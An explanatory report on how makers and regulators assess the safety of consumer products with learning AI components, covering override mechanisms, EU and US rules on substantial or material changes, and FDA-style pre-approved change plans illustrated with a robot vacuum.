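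The maker also has to compare each update with the version last assessed, because small changes can add up. If each weekly update makes the vacuum 1% slower to recognise a baby, it will be about 68% slower to do so after a year. The maker would miss this if it compared each version only with the one before, since no single change looks large.

UL 4600 leaves the hardest decisions to the maker, since UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its worked example and made no specific attempt to list prompts for other applications. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Mahmood Tabaddor of UL nevertheless suggested UL 4600 to CPSC as a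 possible model for consumer products. Its method is a reasonable model, but a vacuum maker would have to write most of the list of hazards itself.

Another UL standard, UL 3300, is more relevant to household products and covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. Tests under such a standard can provide evidence for a safety case, but the maker still has to argue that results from a new robot hold for one that has been learning for a year.

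### Testing the limits instead of every model

Maintaining the claim about the baby is expensive because each new model needs new trials. If the vacuum also learns in the home, 100,000 units can end up running 100,000 different models, and no laboratory can test them all. The claims about stairs and batteries avoid this problem because a simple, fixed mechanism overrides the learned part whenever the product is about to cross a safe limit. TR 5469 calls such a mechanism a supervision function and the arrangement a safety cage.

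A tester can then disconnect the model and substitute a program that behaves as badly as possible, driving at the stairs at full speed, from every angle, with a full dustbin and a nearly flat battery. If the override works every time, the tester has good reason to expect it to work for any model that sends its commands through the same connection, including models not yet trained. This test also supplies the worst case that Tabaddor found missing from standards testing for AI.

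The override has to be out of the model's reach, preferably with its own sensor and circuit, and an update to the model must not be able to alter it. It also has to act in time. A vacuum moving at speed v travels a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops, where t is the time the override takes to react and a is the braking deceleration. Suppose the sensor detects a drop 10 centimetres ahead, the override reacts in 0.05 seconds and the wheels brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 0.3 metres per second the vacuum needs 4.5 centimetres and stops 5.5 centimetres from the edge, just within a 5-centimetre limit. If an update raises the speed to 0.5 metres per second, the vacuum needs 10.8 centimetres and goes over the edge, although nobody has touched the override.

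The safe limits therefore have to include a maximum speed that the model cannot change. TR 5469 notes that a simple cap on a controller's output is usually not enough for machines that move, because they do not respond instantly. Engineers instead work out the combinations of position and speed from which the machine can still stop, and keep it within them.

Limits can also be too tight. TR 5469 warns that a component under very restrictive limits ends up imitating the limiter, which makes the component pointless. For example, a thermostat that may only choose between 19 and 20 degrees can learn little about a family.

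### What the standards allow a learning component to do

TR 5469 includes an example scheme that sorts uses of AI by how closely they relate to a safety function. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it cannot affect the safety function, because the maker has separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

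Under the scheme, components at levels A to C may learn only during development, while those at level D may keep learning in use. According to the report's introduction, learning is restricted because a model that keeps improving itself moves away from the behaviour the testers examined, which undermines their evidence of safety.

The difference between levels C and D is easy to overlook. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the vacuum's override fails once in 100,000 approaches to the stairs. At ten approaches a day, an owner could expect a fall about every 27 years. If the vacuum learns that the landing is dusty and starts approaching the stairs 200 times a day, the owner could expect a fall every 500 days. The learned part has made falls 20 times as frequent, even though the override is as reliable as before. To justify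 level D, the maker would probably have to cap the number of approaches as well, or show that the override is reliable enough for the highest possible number of approaches.

TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements because, according to the British standards body BSI, the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, includes the override strategy in the scope of the first part, as the use of non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The second part will give guidance and the third will give examples. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

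### Where built-in safety runs out

Dave Wilson's gas valve, which shuts when the pilot flame goes out, is an override of this kind. A tester can check the valve by blowing out the flame a thousand times, without knowing anything about the thermostat.

But Wilson's conclusion, that a product safe under human control is likely to be safe under AI control, holds only if the mechanism covers every hazard that the person used to prevent. In slides from the same forum, which are in CPSC's record, Prince noted that taking the human out of the loop "changes the risk profile". An oven's thermostat stops it from overheating, but the cook is the one who notices a plastic tray left inside. Software that has learned to preheat the oven at six o'clock will not detect the tray unless someone has designed it to. In this case a fixed limit can restore the cook's check, for instance if the oven heats only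 after somebody has pressed a button on its door.

A smoke alarm that uses a learned model to distinguish smoke from shower steam is a harder case, because the model's decision is itself the safety function. A heater can fall back on a safe state by shutting off the gas, but the alarm has no safe state, because silence is dangerous in a fire and people will soon remove the battery from an alarm that sounds constantly.

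A fixed threshold can help by making the alarm sound above a certain smoke density, whatever the model's output. If the threshold is too low, steam from every shower sets off the alarm and the model contributes nothing. Raising it leaves people less time to get out when the model makes a mistake. Their safety still depends on the model below the threshold, so the maker has to test each new version, and the scheme in TR 5469 would not let the model learn in the home.

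The argument is weakest for products that talk, and Wilson's own list of consumer products with AI included toy dolls. Fixed mechanisms can limit a doll's volume and the temperature of its battery, but those limits would not stop it from explaining how to light the stove. Asking whether the doll would be safe under human control doesn't help either, because if a person spoke through it by radio, its safety would depend on that person.

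A list of forbidden words is simple and fixed, but it matches words regardless of meaning. A ban on "stove" would block "Stay away from the stove" but allow "Turn the big knob until it clicks". A second model can take meaning into account better. The 2024 OPSS update describes ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, which has safety mechanisms that monitor its conversations and steer them away from inappropriate responses. But a checker that is also a trained model is another learning component, with its own baseline and updates. TR 5469 permits AI monitors, provided the maker considers how independent they are of the system they monitor. Two models from the same supplier may well make the same mistakes.

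The maker of a talking doll can set a fixed limit on its speech by letting it say only approved sentences, as dolls with recorded phrases have always done. That rules out conversation, which is probably why the parents bought the doll. To keep the conversation, the maker has to test what the doll says and retest it whenever the model changes.

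## When does a change require a new assessment?

The law requires a new assessment only after certain changes, which EU laws usually call substantial modifications and US rules call material changes. A careful maker would go further and retest a talking doll whenever its AI model changed. Each law has its own definition, and these definitions work reasonably well when someone fits a bigger motor to a lawnmower, but much less well when a supplier replaces a chatbot overnight.

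### The general rule for consumer products

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation. It allows companies to sell only safe products. Where a product's nature requires it, the safety assessment must consider the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The manufacturer must also analyse the risks before the first sale. The maker of a workout-planning app, for instance, must include the app's learning in that analysis even though a new copy has not learned anything yet.

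Article 13 covers later changes. Anyone "other than the manufacturer" who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties, either for the modified part or, if the change affects the safety of the whole product, for all of it. A modification, whether physical or digital, is substantial if it has an impact on safety and meets all of these conditions:

- it changes the product in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
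- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk;
- consumers did not make the change themselves, or have it made for them, for their own use.

An update that makes a product safer is therefore not substantial, however large it is. The consolidated text of May 2026 does not change these conditions.

The words "other than the manufacturer" matter because the manufacturer is the company most likely to send an update. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a product that a software update has substantially modified "should then be subject to a new risk assessment" if the change affects its safety. But recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

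The articles require makers to keep their technical file up to date and to act if they have reason to believe that a product they sold is dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), each unit is also placed on the market separately. The maker of a physical product with a learning component must therefore analyse the risks of a new model before selling units that contain it, but no article expressly requires a fresh analysis for units already in people's homes, even though they may receive the same model on the same day.

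The guidelines state the rule more broadly, as covering a modification by "any natural or legal person". They describe the result as a new product "from a different manufacturer", which makes little sense if the original manufacturer sent the update. The guidelines are not binding, and the text of Article 13 is fairly clear.

Article 13 also doesn't apply to most household electronics. The EU has separate "harmonisation" laws for many kinds of product, including toys, machinery and radio equipment, and Article 2 of the general regulation exempts products with specific requirements under those laws from Article 13. The duty to consider learning functions still applies, but only for risks that the specific law does not cover. The European Commission gives the self-learning capabilities of low-voltage devices as an example. The maker of a Wi-Fi thermostat may therefore have to consider the thermostat's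 learning functions under the general regulation, even though that regulation's test for later modifications does not apply.

Article 13 therefore covers products that have no such law of their own. The guidelines mention furniture, childcare articles and gymnastic equipment, and they count apps and chatbots as products too. They also treat risks to mental health as safety risks, so a chatbot update that made users anxious could increase the level of risk even if nobody was physically hurt.

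### Which consumer products are high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's "substantial modification" test does apply to a maker's own updates, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets those requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the series that includes this paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

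According to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if its current user keeps using it. The Act exempts learning that the maker planned and documented in advance. Unlike the general regulation, the Act does not require the risk to have increased. The recital explaining the rule, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, sets an even lower threshold because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected".

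These rules are not yet in force for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late.

An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the harmonisation laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus redefined a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

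A gas boiler in which a trained model checks the flame is clearly high-risk. The gas appliance law is on the list and always involves an outside body, and a model that misses a dead flame could let gas into the kitchen. A robot vacuum's navigation model might also count as a safety component, since a failure could hurt a crawling baby, but a vacuum with Wi-Fi comes under the radio equipment law, which requires an outside body only in some cases and mainly for radio matters. Under the Omnibus, assessment required solely for risks other than health and safety, such as interference, does not make a product high-risk.

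A smoke alarm's model performs a safety function when it tells smoke from steam, yet surprisingly it could change without triggering the AI Act's rule on substantial modification. The EU regulates smoke alarms as construction products, and the construction products law is not in the Act's Annex I. Adding Wi-Fi brings in the radio law, with the same result as for the vacuum.

It is unclear whether talking toys count as high-risk. The toy law is on the list, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives toys as an example of products to which the rules will apply from August 2028. But toy makers may usually assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements, so the law arguably does not "require" an outside body. The amended Article 43 suggests that toys can still be high-risk, because it lets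 makers of high-risk products keep any self-assessment option in their product law. That would be pointless if having the option stopped a product from being high-risk.

A toy that guesses a child's mood from the child's voice could also become high-risk, because emotion recognition is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027.

The AI Act has another trigger for products already on sale, which the Omnibus clarified. If a maker sold the first unit of a high-risk toy before the rules applied, it can keep selling identical toys without complying until the system's design undergoes "significant changes", a phrase the law does not define. A maker who replaces the toy's chatbot in 2029 will have to decide whether that is a significant change and, if the toy has ever had a conformity assessment under the Act, whether it is a substantial modification.

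### Machinery and toys

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from January 2027. It covers garden machines such as robot lawnmowers, but most Wi-Fi household appliances come under other laws.

The EU Machinery Regulation has the narrowest test of the EU laws compared here. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable and strong. An update that made a lawnmower slower to detect a hedgehog would not be substantial unless correcting the problem required one of these protections. Arguably, a manufacturer's own update is always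 "planned by the manufacturer" and so can never qualify.

The regulation is stricter about design. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour", which may be full or partial, for the way machines change through learning. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that this behaviour could foreseeably create later in the machine's life. The maker must also set limits for the safety functions, and the machine may not learn any setting that could lead to a dangerous situation. This is close to the idea of safe limits, because it restricts how the lawnmower may change instead of requiring a reassessment each time it learns.

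If a machine learning system performs a safety function and its behaviour is self-evolving, an outside body must assess it before sale, even if the maker has followed every standard. Once the body has approved a type of machine, the maker must tell it about later modifications that may affect conformity and get further approval for them. It is less clear whether the requirement for outside assessment covers a model that is trained at the factory and then locked, so that it does not evolve in use.

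The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that in principle a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

The law on toys is changing more slowly. The new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, entered into force at the start of 2026 but applies only from 1 August 2030. It requires a safety assessment before sale, which for digital toys must cover risks to children's mental health where relevant. Until then, a 2009 directive requires makers to take adequate account of changes in a toy's design or characteristics during production. Any certificate an outside body has issued for a toy must be reviewed after a change to the manufacturing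 process, raw materials or components, and at least every five years.

A speech chip soldered into a toy bear is clearly a component. The 2009 directive is unclear about whether the term also covers a chatbot that is essential to the bear's conversation but runs in a data centre.

### The American rule on material changes

In the United States, part 1107 of CPSC's regulations, a 2011 rule, requires manufacturers of children's products to send samples to an outside laboratory, and to do so again after a material change. A change to the design, to how the factory makes the product or to where its parts come from is material if a careful manufacturer would realise that it "could affect the product's ability to comply" with the safety rules. The manufacturer must send samples of the changed product to a CPSC-accepted laboratory before certifying it. If the change concerns only one component,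 testing that component may be enough, but a manufacturer in doubt should retest the finished product.

"Could affect" is a low threshold. If a new paint might contain too much lead, the maker has to test it, even without evidence that it does. But the threshold concerns only the safety rules that already apply to the product. The federal toy standard covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, batteries and toxic substances, and has no requirement for what a toy may tell a child. A toy bear therefore needs new testing if its maker changes the paint on its nose, but normally not if the maker gives it a new chatbot.

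The rule is also a poor fit for updates because it governs certification, which happens before products go on sale. Updating the model in toy bears that have already been sold may not require a new certificate. The rule also doesn't cover products for general use, so it would not apply to an ordinary smoke alarm or thermostat.

### Who decides, and who does the work?

Under all these laws, the company responsible for a change normally makes the first judgement about whether that change requires a new assessment. Authorities can disagree, but they usually get involved only after a complaint, an accident or an inspection.

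| Law | Who decides first | Who reassesses | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | The company that modifies the product | The same company | Technical file, kept up to date and for 10 years after sale begins |
| AI Act | The provider, normally the maker | The maker or an outside body, depending on the product law and standards | Technical documentation, kept for 10 years |
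| Machinery Regulation | The company that modifies the machine | An outside body for self-evolving safety functions, often the maker otherwise | Technical file for 10 years, and a log of safety software versions for 5 years after each upload |
| Toy directive of 2009 | The maker, or the outside body that certified the toy | The maker if standards cover all the requirements, otherwise an outside body | Technical file for 10 years |
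| US rule for children's products | The maker, exercising due care | A CPSC-accepted laboratory | Description of each material change, with test results, for 5 years |

The machinery log is the most useful of these records for a product that changes, because an investigator can use it to find out which software a lawnmower was running on the day of an accident. The machinery regulation also requires machines to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep it for a year. Under the general regulation, the guidelines require one technical file per product model, not per unit. This file describes the app or device as released and need not cover what 100,000 copies have learned since.

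Makers who assess their own updates already have the training data and the old test results, and can start testing the same afternoon. But they lose money if an update has to wait, so they have a stake in the result. An outside body has less of a stake, though the maker pays its fees, and it may notice a hazard that the maker's engineers have stopped seeing. It is also slower. A toy maker that released a new model every month and waited six weeks for each review would always have at least one update in the queue.

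The Omnibus mostly leaves the choice between self-assessment and an outside body to the existing product laws. A toy maker may assess a high-risk system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's equivalent specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements as well as those for toys. If the standards are still missing in August 2028, the maker will need an outside body. Those bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules take effect, and they may have little spare capacity that summer.

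### Four changes

The table shows how differently the tests apply to four kinds of change. Each entry is for a product that the law in question covers.

| Change | General Product Safety Regulation | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | US children's products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security patch slightly alters a model | Not under Article 13 if the maker sends it | Unclear | Almost certainly not | Only if it could affect compliance with a safety rule |
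| Ten small updates add up to a large change | Not under Article 13 if the maker sends them | Probably, but unclear when | Only if further protection becomes necessary | Only if they could affect compliance with a safety rule |
| A supplier silently replaces a remote model | Possibly, with the supplier as manufacturer | Depends on what the first assessment covered | Only if further protection becomes necessary | Depends partly on what the maker should have known |
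| The product learns as foreseen | No | No, if planned and documented | No, within the set limits | Normally not |

Suppose a security patch replaces a mathematical library that a camera's model uses to recognise people. The new library rounds numbers slightly differently, so the model now gives a different answer for one picture in 10,000. The patch was not meant to change recognition, and most engineers would call it maintenance.

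Under the AI Act, it is harder to be sure whether a security patch requires a new assessment. Cybersecurity is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a patch that improves it literally affects compliance. CERRE explains that the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, allows software updates to count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. That test also depends on what counts as affecting compliance, so it does not resolve the uncertainty. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, has a more practical test based on whether an update brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. CERRE considers this a useful method for the AI Act, though the thresholds would have to be different.

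Even that test is partly circular, because the maker needs a new assessment if the risk has increased, but cannot know whether it has increased without assessing the update. An engineer can often settle the question for a metal part by looking at the drawing, but somebody has to run a trained model to find out. In practice, every update needs at least a quick check, and the legal test determines only whether a full assessment should follow.

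None of the definitions mentions small changes that add up. Suppose a robot lawnmower moves at half a metre per second, and its maker sends ten updates that each make it 0.05 seconds slower to react to a foot. Each update adds only 2.5 centimetres to the distance the mower travels before it starts to brake, but together they add 25 centimetres, about the length of a person's foot.

The general regulation compares a modification with the *initial* risk assessment, and the AI Act compares a change with the *initial* conformity assessment. The natural reading is that the tenth version should be judged against the first assessed version, not the ninth. But both laws refer to "a modification" or "a change" in the singular, so a maker could argue that no single update was substantial. CERRE treats a similar case, a model that its owner regularly retrains on the latest year of data, as a grey area.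 If every version is compared with the assessed one, the maker's argument fails, because one of the small updates will eventually take the product outside what the assessment covered.

When a supplier silently changes a component, it may be unclear who modified the product. Suppose a workout app gets its advice from a chatbot supplier, which replaces the model without telling anyone, and the new model recommends heavier weights to beginners. The supplier is a company other than the manufacturer, the first risk assessment did not foresee the change, and the risk has increased. If the change also counts as a digital modification of the app, the supplier would legally become the app's manufacturer, perhaps without knowing that the app exists.

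The general regulation could also be read as treating a remote model as separate from the app. It requires makers to consider the effect of "non-embedded items" that determine or change how a product works, and a remote model fits that description quite well. If the model is a separate item, replacing it may not modify the app, in which case Article 13 would not apply even if the change made the app dangerous.

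For high-risk systems, CERRE concludes that a supplier's model swap is substantial or not depending on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. The Omnibus gives makers a way to find out about a swap, because it requires a maker and its model supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. That information should include advance notice of a new model. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model, the kind that talking toys use.

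In the United States, whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on what a careful manufacturer should have known. Chauvin and colleagues detected likely model changes by sending one letter to each endpoint every hour. Not knowing that a model had been silently swapped might once have been a good excuse, but it will be harder to use for a manufacturer that could have run the same check. The excuse matters only if a safety rule covers what the model does.

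An update to one product can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where a routine update to one system, covered by a plan approved in advance, alters the scores that the system passes to a second one. The second system becomes less accurate although nobody has changed it. In a home, a camera's new face recogniser might give higher confidence scores, and a door lock that opens at a score of 90 might then admit strangers. The makers of both products have to consider such interactions in their first assessments, but tests of one product at a time are likely to miss this change.

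The laws agree most about learning that was foreseen in the first assessment, and none of them requires a new assessment for it. They differ on what counts as foreseeing a change. A maker could write that its app "adapts to the user" and claim to have foreseen every adaptation. That claim should fail under the AI Act, because the European Commission's text of the recital requires the maker to have determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. It is more likely to succeed under the general regulation, which refers only to a manner of change not foreseen in the risk assessment.

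CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, since a broader one means more work before the first sale but fewer reassessments later. A broad assessment is fine if the maker has tested the whole range it covers. For example, if a maker assesses a thermostat for settings from 16 to 24 degrees and tests it at both ends, the maker has foreseen a household that likes 23. If the assessment only mentions that the thermostat learns, the maker hasn't foreseen any particular setting.

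### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a low threshold is that harm from a changed model can be hard to see, as when a vacuum retrained to avoid cables gets worse at avoiding pets. Under a high threshold, the maker skips an assessment because it believes nothing important has changed, which is what the assessment would test. The general regulation also requires companies to take account of the precautionary principle, which the Commission's guidelines explain as acting when there is reason to doubt a product's safety.

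A low threshold would cost less if most reassessments were partial. Under the general regulation, someone who substantially modifies a product does not have to repeat tests for aspects the change leaves alone, but must show that the change does not affect the product as a whole. This is easy with a new battery, which does not affect the strength of the handle. It can be difficult to show that retraining a model has left any learned behaviour unaffected. Separate safety mechanisms, such as a vacuum's stair override, help because their old test results often still hold.

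The case for a high threshold is that safety fixes are also changes, so requiring a new assessment delays them. Suppose a fault in 500,000 smoke alarms causes 50 injuries a year, and the maker has a new model that corrects it. If reassessment takes eight weeks, nearly eight people will be hurt while the maker waits. Skipping the assessment is also risky. Suppose one such fix in fifty introduces a new fault that is just as harmful, and that nobody would notice it for a year without the assessment. Assessing each fix before release would then prevent an average of one injury per fix, while the delay would lead to almost eight.

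On those figures, the maker should send the fix and complete the assessment afterwards. The assessment should come first if a new fault could be more than about eight times as harmful as the old one, as it might be if the update could silence the alarm altogether. It should also come first if the update only gives the alarm a friendlier voice, because waiting for that injures nobody and even a small chance of a new fault justifies the eight-week delay.

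The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it should wait for a new assessment. The general regulation's test is better because it depends on whether the risk has increased, while the AI Act's definition could apply to a change that improves safety as easily as to one that reduces it. The Act's exemption for products already on sale could also discourage improvements. A maker whose toy is exempt because it went on sale before August 2028 could lose the exemption by redesigning the toy's chatbot to be safer, so it might keep the old one.

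In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list which changes count as substantial and which do not, as EU guidance on medical device software already does, and that they cover changes to more than the model. A toy maker can change what a toy will discuss with a child without changing the model, by rewriting the instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation or by loosening the filter on its answers.

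## Can changes be approved in advance?

A maker could avoid much of the wait for reassessments by having its planned updates approved before the first sale. FDA already does this for medical devices through the predetermined change control plan, which was still a proposal when Alterovitz described it at the 2021 forum. Once FDA has authorised a device and its plan together, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

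FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices with AI. It recommends the same three parts for a plan as the 2024 version, which explains each at length. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who does not follow it has to persuade FDA in some other way.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned modifications. FDA advises makers to list a limited number of specific changes that they can test. For each change, the maker states whether software will make it automatically, whether every unit will receive it, and how often to expect it. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of camera, and improving results for a group of patients underrepresented in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. For automatic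 changes, FDA suggests setting boundaries on how far the updates can go, much like safe limits.

The second part is the modification protocol, which describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. It also tests functions that the update was not meant to affect. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

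The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since updates that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together.

### What falls outside a plan

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall by no more than a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable drop and is set before testing. If the retrained model gives fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, the maker can release it.

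Suppose the maker then discovers that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker has to apply again before claiming this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another of FDA's examples, a maker of ventilator software makes exactly the change it planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it also needs a new application.

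The August version includes a flowchart for such decisions, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Broadly, a significant change needs a new application unless the maker both listed it in the plan and followed the protocol. A maker who releases a change that needs an application without one is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which FDA can seize. Changing the plan usually requires approval too, so a maker cannot simply lower a pass mark after a model fails to reach it.

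### Two plans for a watch

In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have high blood pressure. Adults can use it at home without a prescription. A light sensor in the watch records the pulse, a trained model scores the recordings, and software on the owner's phone looks for a pattern over 30 days. According to the FDA's summary (2025), the feature identified 41.2% of people with high blood pressure in the main study and wrongly notified about 8% of those without it.

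The plan allows Apple to retrain the model, add demographic data as an input, change how the model processes the pulse signal, and store the model's numbers less precisely to save space. Apple may also change the rule for sending a notification and reduce the data the rule needs. The plan does not allow the model to keep learning on the owner's watch. Apple must finish training and lock each version before release, and update the instructions to explain the change.

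There are two test methods. In one, participants wear a single watch. In the other, which is for updates that come with a new version of the watch, they wear two watches for 30 days, one on each wrist, and swap them on day 15 so that a difference between wrists isn't mistaken for a difference between watches. Under both methods, Apple has to show that the update is not inferior to the *initial* release, so small losses cannot build up from one version to the next.

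The public summary does not give the margin, which largely determines how strict the test is. If it were five percentage points, sensitivity could fall from about 41% to 36%, and 50 more of every 1,000 users with high blood pressure would get no warning. A month-long test can also miss errors that accumulate. When Apple followed people through six 30-day periods over two years, about 14% of those without high blood pressure received a notification at some point, compared with 8% in the one-month study. The tests for updates listed in the summary do not include a repeat of the two-year study.

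An earlier plan, which FDA cleared in 2023 for the watch's irregular heartbeat warnings, is clearer about what must stay the same. According to the FDA summary, republished by the company Innolitics, Apple may retrain the model that classifies each pulse recording but must keep its architecture and number of parameters. It may not change the type of sensor signal, the type of output or the intended use. A single update also may not change both the model and the separate rule for how many irregular recordings trigger a warning. This restriction makes it much easier to find the cause of a problem.

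The test for changing the rule looks weaker because the only measure in the summary is positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose the old rule warns 125 people, 100 of them correctly (80%), and a stricter rule warns 70, 60 of them correctly (86%). The stricter rule does better on this measure, although 40 people with an irregular heartbeat no longer get a warning.

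### What Europe reviews before sale

Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar exemption for planned learning, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must determine the changes by the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. A maker who sends planned updates to a locked model can probably rely instead on the Act's definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

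The regimes differ most in who reviews the plan. FDA reviews every plan itself and must be satisfied with each listed change. If the maker cannot fix a plan's weaknesses, FDA may authorise the device without the plan. Under the AI Act, an outside body reviews the documentation for some products, but the maker assesses others itself. A toy maker entitled to assess its own high-risk toy would in effect approve its own plan. FDA also publishes a summary of each device it clears, whereas a maker's technical documentation in Europe is normally available only to authorities and assessors.

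It is also less clear what a European plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a maker must give about future changes. FDA's guidance, by contrast, has pages of questions on matters such as who labelled the test data and how the maker will choose the sample size.

However, Article 43 deals directly with products that learn in use. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of medical AI, notes that medical devices on the market generally have locked models. Both of Apple's plans rule out learning in the field, so the watch provides no evidence that advance approval would work for a thermostat that learns at home.

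Medical regulators are nevertheless extending the use of pre-approved change plans. FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on the plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. An international forum of regulators has agreed on principles for adopting them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A proposed reform would add the plans to EU medical device law.

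### Would it work without a regulator's approval?

A vacuum maker has no application to attach a plan to. It would also gain little from a plan, since it can usually send updates whenever it likes.

Even medical device makers rarely use plans, though plans can spare them repeated applications. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some makers may not expect to change their models. Either way, vacuum makers are unlikely to adopt plans in large numbers without outside pressure.

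A testing company could supply that pressure. Many makers already pay for a safety certificate, and the company issuing it could review the plan along with the product. The maker could then send planned updates without renewing the certificate, but would lose the certificate if it broke the plan. Losing a certificate is a weaker threat than seizure, but it matters if shops refuse to stock uncertified vacuums.

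A plan would have some value even if no outsider reviewed it. A maker who has spent six months on a new model will be tempted to excuse a poor result with pets. That is harder to do if the maker put the pass mark on file the year before.

The method suits talking toys least. When a supplier replaces a language model, nearly everything the toy says can change at once, and the toy maker cannot describe the difference in advance. FDA has not settled how to handle such models in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper to gather views on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (FDA, 2026). For now, a toy maker's plan could reasonably cover small changes to the toy's filter or instructions but exclude any new language model.

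### A plan for a robot vacuum

A robot vacuum is a better candidate, because its maker can measure most of what matters with a ruler, a clock and some dummies. For the vacuum in the safety case, with its stair override, thermal switch and recognition model, a short plan might permit these changes (the figures are only illustrations):

| Permitted change | Test before release | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
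| Retrain the recognition model on new pictures from the same type of camera | 2,000 runs towards dummies of crawling babies and pets, in varied light, and 500 towards cables | It touches a dummy in at most 10 runs, and does no worse than the first version by more than 3 runs with dummies or 10 with cables |
| Change how the vacuum plans its route | Simulated cleaning in 200 home layouts | At most 20 approaches to a drop per day in any layout |
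| Let each vacuum learn its home's layout and a cleaning schedule | The same simulation, using the most awkward layouts and schedules the software can store | The same limit of 20 approaches |
| Any of these | A program that behaves as badly as possible drives the vacuum at stairs 1,000 times | It stops at least 5 centimetres from the edge every time |

The limit on approaches keeps falls rare even though the override occasionally fails. At one failure in 100,000 approaches, the owner could expect a fall about every 14 years.

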